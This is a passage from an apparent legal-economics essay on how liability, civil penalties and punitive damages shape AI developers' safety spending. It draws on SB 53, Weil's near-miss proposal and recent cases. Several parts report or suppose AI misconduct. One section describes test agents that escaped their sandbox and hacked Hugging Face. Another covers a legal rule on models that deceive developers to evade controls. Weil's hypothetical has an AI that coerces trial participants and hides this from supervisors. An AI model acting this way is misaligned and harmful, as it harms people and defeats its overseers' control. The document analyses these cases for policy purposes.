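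Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, behaved similarly in a later experiment about speeding. They earned 60 cents for a trip within the limit and $1 for a fast one, minus a fine if the police caught them. The police used either a one-in-three chance of a 90-cent fine or a two-in-three chance of a 45-cent fine, so the average fine was 30 cents either way. The students sped significantly less when they didn't know which system was in force. Results were more mixed in a different driving game, where players tended to avoid unknown monitoring when overall monitoring was heavy but seemed attracted to it when monitoring was light.

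These experiments do not show that vaguer laws would make AI companies safer. The students were risking a few dollars of their own, and Baker and colleagues warn that people treat small and large risks differently. The chance of being caught in their experiment was never below 5%, far above any plausible yearly chance of an AI catastrophe. The students were also deciding whether to break a rule, not how much to spend on preventing an accident. A company has lawyers and financial models to help it estimate average costs, although a few executives may still make the final decision on instinct. The experiments do give some reason to think that unpredictable enforcement of a simple rule, such as random inspections, would deter those executives more than its average cost suggests.

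### Open questions in American courts

American developers face uncertainty about whether they can be liable at all and about how careful they must be. Uncertainty about the standard of care can encourage extra spending, because being more careful improves a firm's chances of avoiding liability. But if a court might reject a claim however careless the firm was, extra care doesn't make that rejection more likely, so this uncertainty only encourages the firm to spend less. Calfee and Craswell make the same point about defenses that depend on the victim's own carelessness.

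Suppose the developer knows the standard is $150 million but thinks there is an 80% chance that courts will throw out any claim against it. If it ignores the standard, it does best by spending $69 million on safety, which leaves it with $50 million in expected damages. The total of $119 million is less than the $150 million it would spend to comply. If the chance of dismissal were only 50%, ignoring the standard would cost $165 million, so the developer would comply in full. It stops complying when the chance of dismissal rises above about 63%. Under strict liability, even a 50% chance of dismissal would reduce spending from $150 million to $115 million.

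Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. If it does, victims can sue under product-liability law, which in many states is stricter than ordinary negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that courts had seldom considered whether software is a product, and that the usual answer seemed to be no unless it was part of a physical object. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using a chatbot. The claims could cover defects in the app, but not the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial, and other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

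Courts also have to decide what a developer owes to strangers whom someone else harms with its model. Courts tend to excuse a product's maker when it could not have foreseen a third party's misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the AI industry's own public warnings about misuse will make this defense harder to use. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs make the more specific argument that OpenAI ignored internal warnings.

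Courts may not hold AI developers liable even for misuse that was foreseeable. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such lawsuits would be bad for society, and states have disagreed about liability for mass shootings. They could also disagree about AI. If courts broadly accepted the First Amendment defense that OpenAI raised in November, they could dismiss a claim without considering how much the company had spent on safety.

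These doubts may last for years because most viable injury claims settle, as *Garcia* did, and so produce little new law. Claims that do not settle can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the prospect of a long and expensive lawsuit can itself encourage a company to be careful. This effect probably matters more for ordinary injuries than for a catastrophe, where legal fees would be tiny compared with the damages.

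Developers also can't be sure that courts would award full damages for the largest disasters, because judges sometimes limit a company's liability when they consider an "enormous" or "indeterminate" bill unfair or bad for society. If the developer in the running example expected a court to halve a $100 billion award, it would cut its safety spending just as it would under a $50 billion cap.

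## What fixed civil penalties reach and miss

A civil penalty avoids several of the uncertainties that weaken a claim for damages. The state only has to show that the developer broke a rule. It doesn't have to wait for a disaster, prove what caused it or persuade a court to put a figure on the harm. The developer can also usually pay the penalty. A company with $10 billion could pay a $300 million fine but not the damages from a $100 billion catastrophe, and it knows this when it decides whether to comply.

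### How large a penalty has to be

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, modeled an offender who compares the gain from an offense with the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A firm that skips a required safety measure gains the money it saves. If the measure costs c, the regulator catches violations with probability d and the penalty is F, a risk-neutral firm complies when

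dF > c

Suppose a law required the developer in the running example to spend $150 million a year on safety, the amount that is best for society. The penalty for a violation would have to exceed $150 million if the regulator caught every violation, $300 million if it had an even chance of catching one, and $1.5 billion if it had a one-in-ten chance.

These figures leave out liability, which already gives the developer some reason to spend on safety. Under strict liability, a developer that can lose at most $10 billion bears $85 million a year in safety spending and expected damages. If it spent the required $150 million, its expected damages would fall to about $5 million, for a total of $155 million. Complying therefore costs it about $70 million more than ignoring the rule. With a 50% chance of detection, a penalty of about $140 million is enough to make it comply, less than half of what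 the state would need without liability.

In Becker's formula, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection. Inspectors cost money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so in theory the cheapest policy is to inspect rarely and impose very large fines. But no firm can pay more than it has, which limits this approach. Becker also noted a common view that offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, which in his model means they like taking risks.

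### What counts as one violation

The total a firm can be fined depends on how violations are counted as well as on the maximum fine in the statute. A $1 million penalty that applies only once can't make a firm spend $150 million on safety. If the penalty applies every day, it reaches $300 million in ten months. At $1,000 a day, reaching that total would take more than 800 years.

Under American consumer-protection laws, small penalties per violation can add up to large totals. California's Unfair Competition Law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a trial judge counted about 275,000 violations of this law and a similar one on false advertising, and imposed $1,250 for each. The total was $344 million, which an appeals court reduced to $302 million in 2022. Florida is now seeking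 up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At that maximum, a court that counted 30,000 violations could impose $300 million, and ChatGPT has far more than 30,000 users.

But this kind of counting also removes much of the predictability that is supposed to distinguish a penalty from damages. The developer knows the penalty for one violation but has to guess the number of violations, which a judge may settle years later. It is then in much the same position as a firm facing an unpredictable damages award.

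### The penalties now in law

Three American states and the European Union have penalties aimed at developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027; safety framework and audit duties January 2028 |
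| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 for fines |

The American figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's legislature passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, and amendments in 2026 reduced them to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois also charges $1,000 a day for failing to file or correct a disclosure statement, which identifies the developer and its contacts. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that this structure follows New York's.

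The state penalties are tiny relative to a leading developer's revenue. Anthropic's securities filing reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes. With an even chance of detection, the penalties would justify the hypothetical developer's $150 million of safety spending only after more than 300 separate violations of SB 53, or 101 violations in New York or Illinois. SB 53 does not define how to count violations.

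California considered much larger penalties in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $1 billion, a second violation could have cost the developer $300 million. The penalties would have applied only where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so they would have done less to enforce routine precautions than one would expect from their size.

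The maximum European fine grows with the company. At 3% of yearly turnover, it exceeds $300 million for any developer with turnover above $10 billion. If Anthropic earned $17 billion every quarter, 3% of its yearly revenue would be about $2 billion, though the Act uses the previous financial year's turnover, which is much lower for a fast-growing company. Besides publishing documents, developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer for breaking these rules, giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model. On paper, this is the only one of the four laws whose maximum fine could make a very large safety program worth its cost. The amount a developer should expect to pay depends on how willing the Commission is to use its power to fine,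 which it has had only since August.

### Incidents that no rule covers

The first serious test of SB 53 depended on the law's definitions rather than the size of its penalty. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. California officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

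*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Finally, it must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. According to a California Legislature analysis, late changes to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

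If no rule covers an incident, the expected penalty is zero, whatever the maximum. Narrowing the law's coverage may therefore have weakened it more than cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California does not appear to have announced any SB 53 penalty by early December 2026. In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI disputed the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

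Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on laws older than SB 53 when he sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face hack. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the conduct. SB 53's penalty section offers neither remedy. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

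### What a small penalty can secure

A $1 million penalty can still make a developer do things that cost less than $1 million if violations are easy to detect. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework (its written plan for managing catastrophic risks) or a report on a new model, so the chance of detection is close to 100%. Writing up the results is also cheap for a company that already does the testing. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

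Incident reports are harder to secure, because a report may alert victims, regulators and journalists to something they would otherwise never have discovered. If reporting an incident raises the chance of a $1 billion judgment by one percentage point, it adds $10 million to the developer's expected liability, ten times the most it could owe California for not reporting. The developer also may not know what happened. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, days later.

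SB 53 partly addresses this by barring developers from retaliating when employees who work on critical safety risks tell the Attorney General about a violation or a serious catastrophic danger. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees. Each potential whistleblower raises the chance that hiding an incident will fail, and a developer caught hiding one would probably face much more than the statutory penalty.

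From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, give it access to the materials it needs and publish a summary of its findings. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that failing to arrange the audit is itself a violation. That violation would be easy to spot, since no summary would appear. The audit also makes it easier to detect a developer that quietly ignores its own framework.

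Scott Wisor, an advocate who helped shape the Illinois law, told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a company could follow its framework exactly, pass the audit and still release something dangerous. The industry group TechNet had the opposite worry, that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Two laws that California passed in September 2026 may eventually help with TechNet's concern. They set criteria for independent AI verification organizations and require a registry of auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

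Wisor's objection applies to all three state laws because each developer largely writes the framework it must obey. SB 53 also allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that promises ten difficult tests has more ways to break the law than one that promises to "consider appropriate testing." The penalty for breaking a promise could discourage developers from making precise ones, although an obviously vague framework might embarrass a company in front of regulators and its own staff.

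### A written record for later lawsuits

The documents may matter more in a damages case than the penalties do. SB 53 leaves other legal duties and remedies intact, so victims can still sue a developer that has paid the state a $1 million penalty. If the developer promised a test in its framework and then skipped it, a plaintiff can argue that the company knew about the precaution and considered it reasonable. Illinois requires developers to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use and five more years, so plaintiffs can demand it even if a disaster happens long after the audit.

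In the running example, this effect could matter far more than the penalty. The developer spent $69 million on safety when it had an 80% chance of escaping liability, but met the full $150 million standard of care when that chance was 50%. A written record that raised victims' chance of proving carelessness from 20% to 50% would therefore add $81 million a year to safety spending.

Plaintiffs already use developers' statements in this way. Bonta's complaint contrasts OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing with its alleged failure to follow its internal policies. In another November lawsuit, four nonprofits asked a California court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' warnings, including a risk disclosure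 in Anthropic's securities filing. Both cases are at an early stage, so it isn't clear how much weight judges will give such statements. Developers can respond by writing less down, which is a reason to require documents by law.

### Evidence on fines and inspections

Small fines can increase the behavior they penalize. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of them began charging parents 10 shekels, less than $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late pickups roughly doubled at those centers, with no such change at the four without a fine. Parents kept arriving late after the centers dropped the fine in week 17.

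Detection was almost certain, because a teacher was waiting with the child. The fine failed because it was cheap and seems to have turned an obligation into a service that parents could buy. It may also have shown them that nothing worse would happen. A frontier developer could see a $1 million maximum penalty in a similar way, though companies with lawyers and profit targets may have less guilt for a fine to remove than parents do.

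Fines on companies have worked better. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) tracked water pollution from about 200 large American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of this reduction came from the regulator's reputation, since unfined mills also became more careful after seeing another mill fined. Non-monetary sanctions, such as warning letters, had no detectable effect. Regulators did not issue fines at random, so the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain.

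The mills reported their own discharges regularly, so the regulator usually knew about violations. A fine showed the mills that the regulator would act on what it knew. The few frontier AI developers watch one another closely, so a first SB 53 penalty could influence them in the same way.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar, eligible workplaces it hadn't picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces and injury costs by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from fear of fines and how much from inspectors pointing out hazards. Inspectors might be less helpful in pointing out hazards at an AI developer, since the developer's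 own staff usually know the model best.

Publicity can add to the effect of a fine. In 2009 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares penalties just above the cutoff, which usually brought a press release, with nearly equal penalties just below it. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement in compliance. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers feared the reaction of workers, who could demand higher pay or leave. AI developers compete hard for researchers, so they may fear this too, but they already receive so much press attention that one more announcement might change little.

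The American studies suggest that credible enforcement works better than high maximum penalties on paper, at least for relatively inexpensive precautions such as maintaining a treatment plant or guarding a machine. Better detection alone can't compel a precaution that costs far more than the penalty. Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 100% doubles the safety spending that a $1 million penalty can compel, from $500,000 to $1 million. The other $149 million in the running example would have to come from a larger penalty, liability or the developer's concern for its reputation.

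## Punitive damages and charging for near misses

A developer can expect to avoid paying some of the claims against it, and a small civil penalty does little to offset that. Punitive damages can do more, because a court may set them above what the victims lost. Economists have a formula for setting the amount, but American courts look mainly at how badly the defendant behaved.

### The multiplier

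Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The extra money makes up for the occasions when the injurer pays nothing. Total damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that the injurer has to pay. If courts hold a firm liable for one in four of the harms it causes, it should pay four times the harm each time they do, once as compensation and three times as punitive damages.

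Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, works through an example modeled on theirs. A firm runs a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would cause $6 million of damage, an expected harm of $60,000. Changing its operations would limit the damage to $5 million and the expected harm to $50,000, so the change is worth making if it costs less than $10,000. But if the firm has only a one-in-four chance of having to pay, the change lowers its expected liability only from $15,000 to $12,500, and the firm won't spend more than $2,500 on it. Quadrupling the damages restores the $10,000 saving.

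Craswell's main point is that a multiplier of four is often too high. The example assumes that the chance of liability stays at 25% whatever the firm does, but careful firms usually lose in court less often than careless ones. Suppose the change in operations also lowered the chance of liability to 20%. The change would then save the firm $5,000 without a multiplier, so doubling the damages would raise the saving to the $10,000 that the change is worth. Quadrupling them would make the firm willing to pay up to $20,000 for it. A court could avoid this by calculating a separate multiplier for each defendant, but Craswell notes that few legal systems, if any, do so.

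In the running example, a one-in-four chance of paying for a $100 billion catastrophe cuts safety spending under strict liability from $150 million a year to about $80 million. The multiplier would restore that spending by raising damages to $400 billion, which hardly any company could pay. A developer with only $10 billion would lose all of it with or without the multiplier, so the multiplier gives it no added incentive to spend on safety. The formula suits moderate harms that often go unnoticed or unproved, such as a defect that injures scattered customers.

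### What American courts allow

Under the prevailing American rule, courts award punitive damages only for outrageous conduct, such as gross negligence or reckless indifference to other people's rights. Polinsky and Shavell see a tension between this rule and deterrence, and Calandrillo (2012) finds no justifiable basis for the rule. He would award punitive damages even against a firm whose conduct was not egregious, if it had escaped liability before. He also warns that very large awards for merely offensive behavior can deter too much and raise prices.

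The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle a claim against a driver, who was then held liable at trial for more than three times his policy limit. The driver and his wife sued the insurer and won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the punitive award as excessive and told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the plaintiff's actual or potential harm, and how it compares with civil penalties for similar conduct. The Court set no fixed limit, but wrote that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional. Where compensation is substantial, punitive damages of about the same size may be the most the Constitution allows.

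Utah's highest court had defended the $145 million punitive award partly by citing testimony that State Farm would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. Economists make the same argument for multiplying damages, and taken literally it would justify a far larger award. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this reasoning had nothing to do with whether the award was proportionate to the harm.

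The comparison between punitive awards and civil penalties could also matter for AI. In *State Farm*, the $145 million award dwarfed the most relevant fine, which was $10,000. A developer in California could similarly cite SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty as evidence of how seriously the state takes a violation. The justices did not dwell on this comparison, so it probably counts for less than the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, but a small penalty could still weaken the threat of a large award.

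The plaintiff in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a smoker's widow, had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, although it may treat their injuries as evidence of how reprehensible the conduct was. This rules out the most natural use of the multiplier, which is to make one plaintiff's award cover the harm to all the victims who never sued. Krauss, in *Punitive Damages and the Supreme Court*, links the Court's interest in punitive damages to the growth of awards large enough to bankrupt a company.

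*Exxon v. Baker* (2008) arose from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. A jury had awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, which an appeals court halved. According to FindLaw's text of the opinion, the Supreme Court then cut the award to $507.5 million, equal to the compensation. The Court said the main problem was "the stark unpredictability of punitive awards". Juries usually awarded less in punitive damages than in compensation, but a few awarded far more. The Court therefore ruled that punitive damages could not exceed compensation in cases of this kind. The limit applies only to maritime law, though lawyers can cite the reasoning elsewhere.

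The Court was concerned with fairness and wanted similar defendants to receive similar treatment. The ceiling makes awards more predictable by removing the largest ones, but this also lowers the average award, which weakens deterrence because a risk-neutral firm with enough money to pay responds to the average. Even so, Polinsky and Shavell's test offers little support for a punitive award against Exxon, because a tanker stuck on a reef was sure to be noticed and the company had already spent about $2.1 billion on cleanup and agreed to pay at least another $1.2 billion in settlements.

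### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

A recent case involving automated driving shows how these limits work. In 2019 a Tesla Model S using the Autopilot driver-assistance system ran a stop sign in the Florida Keys and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed the driver, who was distracted. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and told it to pay $243 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). Punitive damages made up $200 million of the total.

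The punitive award is almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation, which is within the single-digit range but well above one to one. Nothing suggests that the jury used the economists' formula, but under that formula the award would be about right if Tesla ended up paying for 18% of the harm it was responsible for in crashes like this one.

Fintool's *Tesla Loses $243 Million Autopilot Verdict Appeal* (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek. That limit would be about $130 million. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that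 Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. AI developers have a stake in the result because they also sell new technology that customers can misuse.

### Do punitive damages deter?

Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, compared the four states that did not allow punitive damages (Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington) with the rest of the country. If the threat of punitive damages made companies safer, these four states should have had worse safety records. From 1988 to 1992 they had 10.1 toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, against 10.8 in states that allowed punitive damages but barred companies from insuring against them. In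 both groups, 36% of facilities reduced their toxic discharges. The four states had 31 accidental deaths per 100,000 people, against 35 elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant. Regressions that controlled for differences such as income and industry found no deterrent effect either. Viscusi concluded that legislatures should abolish punitive damages for corporate safety and environmental cases. Exxon, which was then fighting a $5 billion punitive damages award, partly funded his research.

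Luban (1998), in *A Flawed Case Against Punitive Damages*, claimed to find thirteen critical errors in this argument. He argued that a national company may follow the same safety policy everywhere, so the threat of punitive damages in Texas would also protect people in Michigan. He also argued that punishment is a legitimate aim even when it deters nobody. Viscusi replied in *Why There is No Defense of Punitive Damages* (1998) that the study had left out nationally marketed products such as cars for this reason, and that workplace safety and water pollution do respond to differences between states. Eisenberg (1998) also criticized the study, in *Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Punitive Damages*. According to Viscusi, neither critic offered data showing that punitive damages deter.

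Viscusi was right about the missing data, but his own test could easily have missed a real effect. If one damages award in twenty came with punitive damages equal to the compensation, average liability would rise by 5%, and the developer in the running example would spend only about $2.4 million more a year on safety. A comparison between four states and the other 46 would be unlikely to detect such a small change among everything else that affects accident rates. His results are some evidence that ordinary punitive damages were too rare or too small to matter much, but weaker evidence that a large, expected award would fail to improve safety.

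### How erratic are the awards?

Viscusi also argued that punitive damages could not deter companies because companies could not predict them. This claim was already disputed. In *The Predictability of Punitive Damages* (1997), Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues had studied almost 3,000 trials in 75 counties and found that punitive awards rose fairly regularly with compensatory damages. Their model explained 46–47% of the variation in punitive awards on a logarithmic scale.

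Viscusi objected that a logarithmic scale hides the differences that matter to a company, since it makes a $1 million award look only twice as large as a $1,000 award. The model also explained just 12% of the variation in whether a jury would award punitive damages, and it relied on the size of the compensation, which a company does not know when it decides how careful to be.

Another group, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, ran experiments with mock juries. Participants largely agreed about how outrageous a company's conduct was, but they awarded very different sums for similar levels of outrage. The sums tended to rise when participants deliberated as a jury. Exxon had paid for some of this research too, so the Supreme Court declined to rely on it in *Exxon v. Baker*.

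The two groups mostly measured different things. Eisenberg's data came from real trials, where the facts of each case and the lawyers' arguments guide the jury and most awards are modest. The experiments held the facts constant and showed how much the award depends on who is on the jury. The Supreme Court's reading of the trial data supports both groups, since the typical punitive award was smaller than the compensation but the spread was very wide.

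Erratic punitive awards can still deter, because even if juries chose the amounts at random, a company with fewer accidents would face fewer juries. In the accident model, a random punitive award raises the average value of L, so the firm still gains from reducing p(x). But a firm that was careful and had an accident anyway can't expect a smaller award for its care. The variation in awards also weakens deterrence when the largest ones would exceed what the firm can pay.

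### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

The economists' multiplier corrects for firms escaping liability because nobody sues or proves the case. A frontier developer could also escape most of its liability because the harm far exceeds its assets, which is called the judgment-proof problem. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes using punitive damages to charge developers before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, and the incident suggests that it could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would also charge the developer for that risk.

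His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and struggles to recruit volunteers honestly. It deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with an average cost of $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

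The running example gives a simpler case. The developer can pay $10 billion of a $100 billion catastrophe, so $90 billion of the harm never reaches it. Suppose near misses are ten times as likely as the catastrophe, and that safety spending reduces both in the same proportion. Charging the developer an extra $9 billion for each near miss then makes up exactly for the missing $90 billion:

p(x) × 10 + 10p(x) × 9 = p(x) × 100 (in $ billion)

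The developer now spends $150 million a year on safety instead of $35 million, and the yearly risk of a catastrophe falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. The developer expects to pay $45 million a year for near misses and $5 million for the catastrophe, which together equal the full expected harm. If it earned only $170 million a year before safety costs, it would close, as it would under full liability.

The charge works only if near misses are common enough. The table below leaves out compensation for the near misses, which would use up some of the $10 billion.

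| Near misses for each catastrophe | Charge needed per near miss ($ billion) | Charge the developer can pay ($ billion) | Safety spending ($ million a year) | Yearly risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 35 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 69 | 0.25% |
| 5 | 18 | 10 | 124 | 0.08% |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 150 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.05% |

Ten near misses are enough here because the catastrophe costs only ten times what the developer can pay. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but ten would probably be too few for the most extreme risks. If near misses turn out to be rare, he suggests considering a requirement that a regulator approve models before release, as the U.S. Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

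Nobody knows the real ratio of near misses to catastrophes. The Hugging Face hack may count as a near miss, since OpenAI lost control of its agents but no disaster followed. But a single incident is little evidence of how many more would precede a catastrophe, and a model capable of hiding its intentions might cause one without warning. Also, if a developer's executives think that a near miss is very unlikely, the threat of a $9 billion charge will hardly affect their safety budget.

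A near-miss charge also weakens the developer's incentive to spend on safety after it pays. With only $1 billion left to lose, the developer in the example would cut its safety spending to about $39 million a year, even though another near miss could take the remaining $1 billion. The yearly risk of a catastrophe would rise from 0.05% to about 0.45% unless investors put in more money. The state might need to suspend the developer's license to operate, or at least watch it closely, right after the near miss.

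### Objections to the proposal

The most obvious difficulty is that a court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on such an estimate, even if nobody states it, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it could study an actual failure. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* suggests using two sets of tests on the model. One would estimate whether the model could cause a particular kind of catastrophe, and the other how likely it would be to cause one if it could. Jurors would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before the incident. The failure could therefore help experts decide which dangers to examine, but should not raise the jury's estimate of their probability.

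Jurors may find that separation very hard to maintain, because people tend to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. They may also struggle with the arithmetic. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, Viscusi gave 353 people eligible for jury service a formula for setting punitive damages. Few reached the correct amount, and many abandoned the formula when a lawyer suggested a figure or they read about similar awards in the media.

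Moderate mistakes in setting the charge would not ruin the incentive, though. If the court charged $4.5 billion for each near miss instead of $9 billion, the developer would still spend about $120 million a year on safety. If it charged $18 billion, the developer could pay only $10 billion and would spend about $155 million. The larger problem with overcharging is that it could bankrupt a company whose products do more good than harm.

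More worryingly, developers might prevent the near misses but not the catastrophe. Suppose that for $10 million a year the developer could train its models to avoid 90% of near misses, without making a catastrophe any less likely. Near misses would then be only as common as catastrophes. If the charge stayed at $9 billion, the developer would pay for the training, cut its other safety spending to about $67 million and save more than $70 million a year overall. The risk of a catastrophe would be five times as high as under full incentives.

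Weil designed his formula to prevent this. A plaintiff's punitive damages, S, would be

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub>/C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub>/E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm for which damages would be too large for anyone to collect. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total payable harm that the developer should have expected to cause. If a developer halves its near misses without reducing N, C<sub>T</sub> also halves and the charge for each remaining near miss doubles, so its total punitive damages stay the same. The last part of the formula compares E<sub>P</sub> with E<sub>A</sub>. E<sub>P</sub> measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by only 10%. E<sub>A</sub> is the average for all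 the payable harms. The developer therefore pays most for injuries whose prevention would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

This answer works only while the developer can pay the higher charge. With 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, the charge per near miss starts at $90 million and rises to $900 million if the developer suppresses 90% of them. The developer can still pay that. But with ten near misses for each catastrophe, the same suppression would raise the charge from $9 billion to $90 billion. The developer could pay only $10 billion, so it would still profit from suppressing near misses. It could also hide a near miss, since SB 53's penalty for not reporting one is tiny compared with a $9 billion charge.

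The Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages are another serious obstacle. Weil's clinical-trial award is 200 times the compensation. If a near miss in the running example caused $100 million of harm, a $9 billion charge would be 90 times the harm. Limiting punitive damages to nine times compensation would reduce the charge to $900 million and the developer's safety spending to $67 million. A one-to-one limit would leave safety spending at about $39 million, barely more than with no charge.

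Weil acknowledges the problem but notes that some precedents support high ratios. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. Since *Philip Morris*, however, only potential harm to the plaintiff counts toward the ratio, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would be other people. State courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, as Weil proposes, but they cannot remove the constitutional limits on punitive damages. A legislature might do better to impose a civil penalty for dangerous incidents, set by a published formula and paid to the state. That would give developers clearer notice, although the constitutional ban on excessive fines would still apply.

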